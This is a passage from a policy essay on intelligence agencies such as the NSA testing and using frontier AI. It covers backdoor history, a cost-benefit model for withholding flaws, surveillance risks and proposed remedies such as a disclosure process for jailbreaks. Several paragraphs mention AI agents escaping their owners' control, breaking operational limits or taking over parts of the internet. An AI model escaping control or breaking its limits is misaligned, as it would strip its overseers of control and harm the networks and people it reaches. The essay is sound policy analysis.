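Intelligence agencies also give public warnings. In June 2026 an international alliance of them said that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defences were only months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). The NSA's December warning about encryption is another example. Companies may take such warnings more seriously because they assume the agencies know more than they can say.

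People who work on offence can favour safety too. Healey and Daniel recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers. Someone who knows exactly what an exploit can do may worry about it more than an official who has only read a summary.

The defenders could also point out that civilian testers face pressure of their own. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asked the White House about reports that officials had told NIST's centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. According to the Associated Press story, by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, and officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that its findings might be changed or suppressed to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president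 could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

This is a serious problem for the view that being civilian makes a tester independent. But the president also chooses the NSA's director, so it doesn't show that the NSA would be more independent. Congress could strengthen the civilian centre with a larger budget and a legal right to publish, but it could not remove the NSA's interest in hacking without ending one of the agency's main jobs.

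### How AI differs from cryptography

A back door does little harm to the agency that planted it as long as it stays "nobody but us", meaning that no one else can use it. But an AI agent that escapes its owner's control could attack the owner's networks as well as anyone else's, so keeping the agent out of other people's hands wouldn't protect the owner.

The earlier model, in which an agency keeps a flaw when *B* exceeds *sL*, shows why this could make an agency more careful. Suppose *B* is again 20 and *L* is 100, but for a powerful AI agent that might escape, and the agency's own systems are so exposed that *s* rises from one-tenth to one-half. The agency would hold back, because *sL* is now 50, which is more than *B*.

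Competition can reverse this decision. Let *C* be the loss the agency expects if it holds back and a rival does not. It will use the agent when

B + C > sL

If *C* is 40, the agency will knowingly accept a risk to itself and go ahead, because 60 is greater than 50. Even if *C* is a real loss to the whole country, the country will be 40 worse off, because it avoids a loss of 40 and gains 20 but takes on an expected loss of 100.

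Outsiders would find it hard to check *C*, because much of the evidence about foreign AI programmes is secret and comes from the intelligence agencies. If an agency overestimates a rival, it will take risks that it shouldn't, and few people will be able to correct it. According to Rai, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that companies should not accept excessive risks just to stay ahead of competitors. The same advice applies to governments, but each would want some assurance that the others were following it.

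An agency also has a practical reason to want reliable AI, because an unreliable system is a poor weapon. If an AI agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking its limits on each action, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once over 1,000 independent actions, which is a high risk for a secret operation. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

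But agencies can put speed ahead of reliability. Khlaaf and Myers West describe how the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate AI models for defence. They say it ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" and few details about how that unit would test anything. A reliable system can also be unsafe for other people, because a model that always follows orders will follow an order to spy on them.

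AI developers can withdraw a model much faster than standards bodies can replace an algorithm. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas Dual_EC was a NIST standard for nine years. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls every copy. Once a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, other people can keep running it. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the best open-source models less than a year behind the frontier, so withdrawing a model may only delay the spread of its capabilities. People who have already found flaws with the model will also still know about them.

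### Misuse, loss of control and surveillance

Cryptography's history is most relevant to **misuse**, because an agency may want an ability for itself while denying it to everyone else. It can sincerely support strong safeguards on public models and still keep secret the flaws its own model finds. That support would help protect people from criminals, but the secrecy would leave them exposed to anyone else who found the same flaws.

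On **loss of control**, the agency's interests are much closer to the public's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a more capable group of AI agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months, according to Rai. Intelligence agencies would suffer from that too. They are more likely to lose control of a system through haste than to want an uncontrollable one. They might also hide a smaller accident to avoid exposing the operation in which it happened, so other organisations could not learn from it.

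The pressure may be strongest where AI threatens civil liberties. An agency that spies on people too broadly gains the information, while the people it watches suffer the harm, so *s* could be close to zero. Making the model more reliable would not help the people being watched.

Guariglia says that people used to be protected by the high cost of surveillance, because following one person took a lot of work. If an analyst needed ten hours to build a profile of someone, profiling 1,000 people would take about five working years. A model that needed one minute per profile would finish in less than 17 hours. Guariglia gives the example of a model that infers someone's connection to a mosque from their visits to its website, their activity on its social media posts and their phone's location during services.

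The NSA already wants AI to help its analysts search huge collections of data. Its cybersecurity chief said that tasks taking days or weeks would go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Faster searches could help the agency find real threats in lawfully collected information, but they also make it practical to examine many people whom analysts previously had no time to investigate. Mistakes are another danger, because people can't correct a false accusation they never learn about. Khlaaf said in remarks reposted by the AI Now Institute that existing guardrails for surveillance and high-stakes decisions were "deeply lacking".

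### Matching remedies to failures

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A disclosure process for AI findings | The agency gains by keeping a jailbreak or dangerous ability secret | Contracts could keep some findings out of the process |
| Civilian authority over release | Nobody with equal power speaks for the public | Politicians or companies could pressure the civilians |
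| Published reasons | Outsiders can't see why the government acted | Officials could give reasons too vague to check |
| Outside audit | The agency is the only judge of its own claims | Auditors could lack skill or access |
| Deadlines on secrecy | Temporary secrecy becomes permanent | The agency could renew every deadline |

A disclosure process could use the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. The VEP's criteria are similar, but disclosing a jailbreak should do more good than disclosing an ordinary flaw, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can update the safeguards for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install a patch.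 An agency would therefore have a weaker case for keeping the jailbreak secret. New safeguards can also block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did. If a finding is about AI agents escaping control, the process should include alerting other developers, because their systems may have the same problem.

Giving a civilian body authority over releases would require a new law, because the 2026 order creates no power to license models. In June the government used export controls instead, which Greenberg Traurig describes as the first known time the US has used them this way. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants Congress to set testing standards and specify who is in charge and accountable. The NSA could still test models and advise on them, while the civilian body would weigh losses to the whole public and decide whether to delay a release.

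A government could abuse this power to punish a company it dislikes, so companies would need a right to challenge a decision in court. Keeping the system voluntary does not remove the danger. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Ropes & Gray, warns that companies may come to feel they have to comply anyway.

Published reasons would have helped in the Fable 5 dispute. The government could have said how serious it thought the jailbreak was and what Anthropic had to change, without describing the technique. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a similar approach to testing, in which officials would keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simpler screen so that developers would know whether the government would review their models.

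The same article describes a bill that would require independent audits of frontier systems and another that would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Audits should cover the agencies as well as the companies. Inspectors with security clearances could check how the NSA controls its own agents, much as Britain's inspectors examined GCHQ's handling of flaws. They could also review the intelligence behind claims that a rival is about to get ahead, which are otherwise very hard to challenge.

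Disclosure deadlines should depend on what the agency is keeping secret. A few weeks may be enough to fix a jailbreak in a model that one company controls. The deadline for a finding about what a frontier model can do might be up to a year, since freely available models may have caught up by then. Someone outside the agency should decide whether to extend a deadline.

These measures would do less to protect civil liberties, because an agency could follow all of them and still use a reliable, well-tested model to watch too many people. Guariglia therefore wants direct limits on the data agencies can collect. He supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying personal data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 219 votes to 199 in 2024, but it had not become law when he testified.
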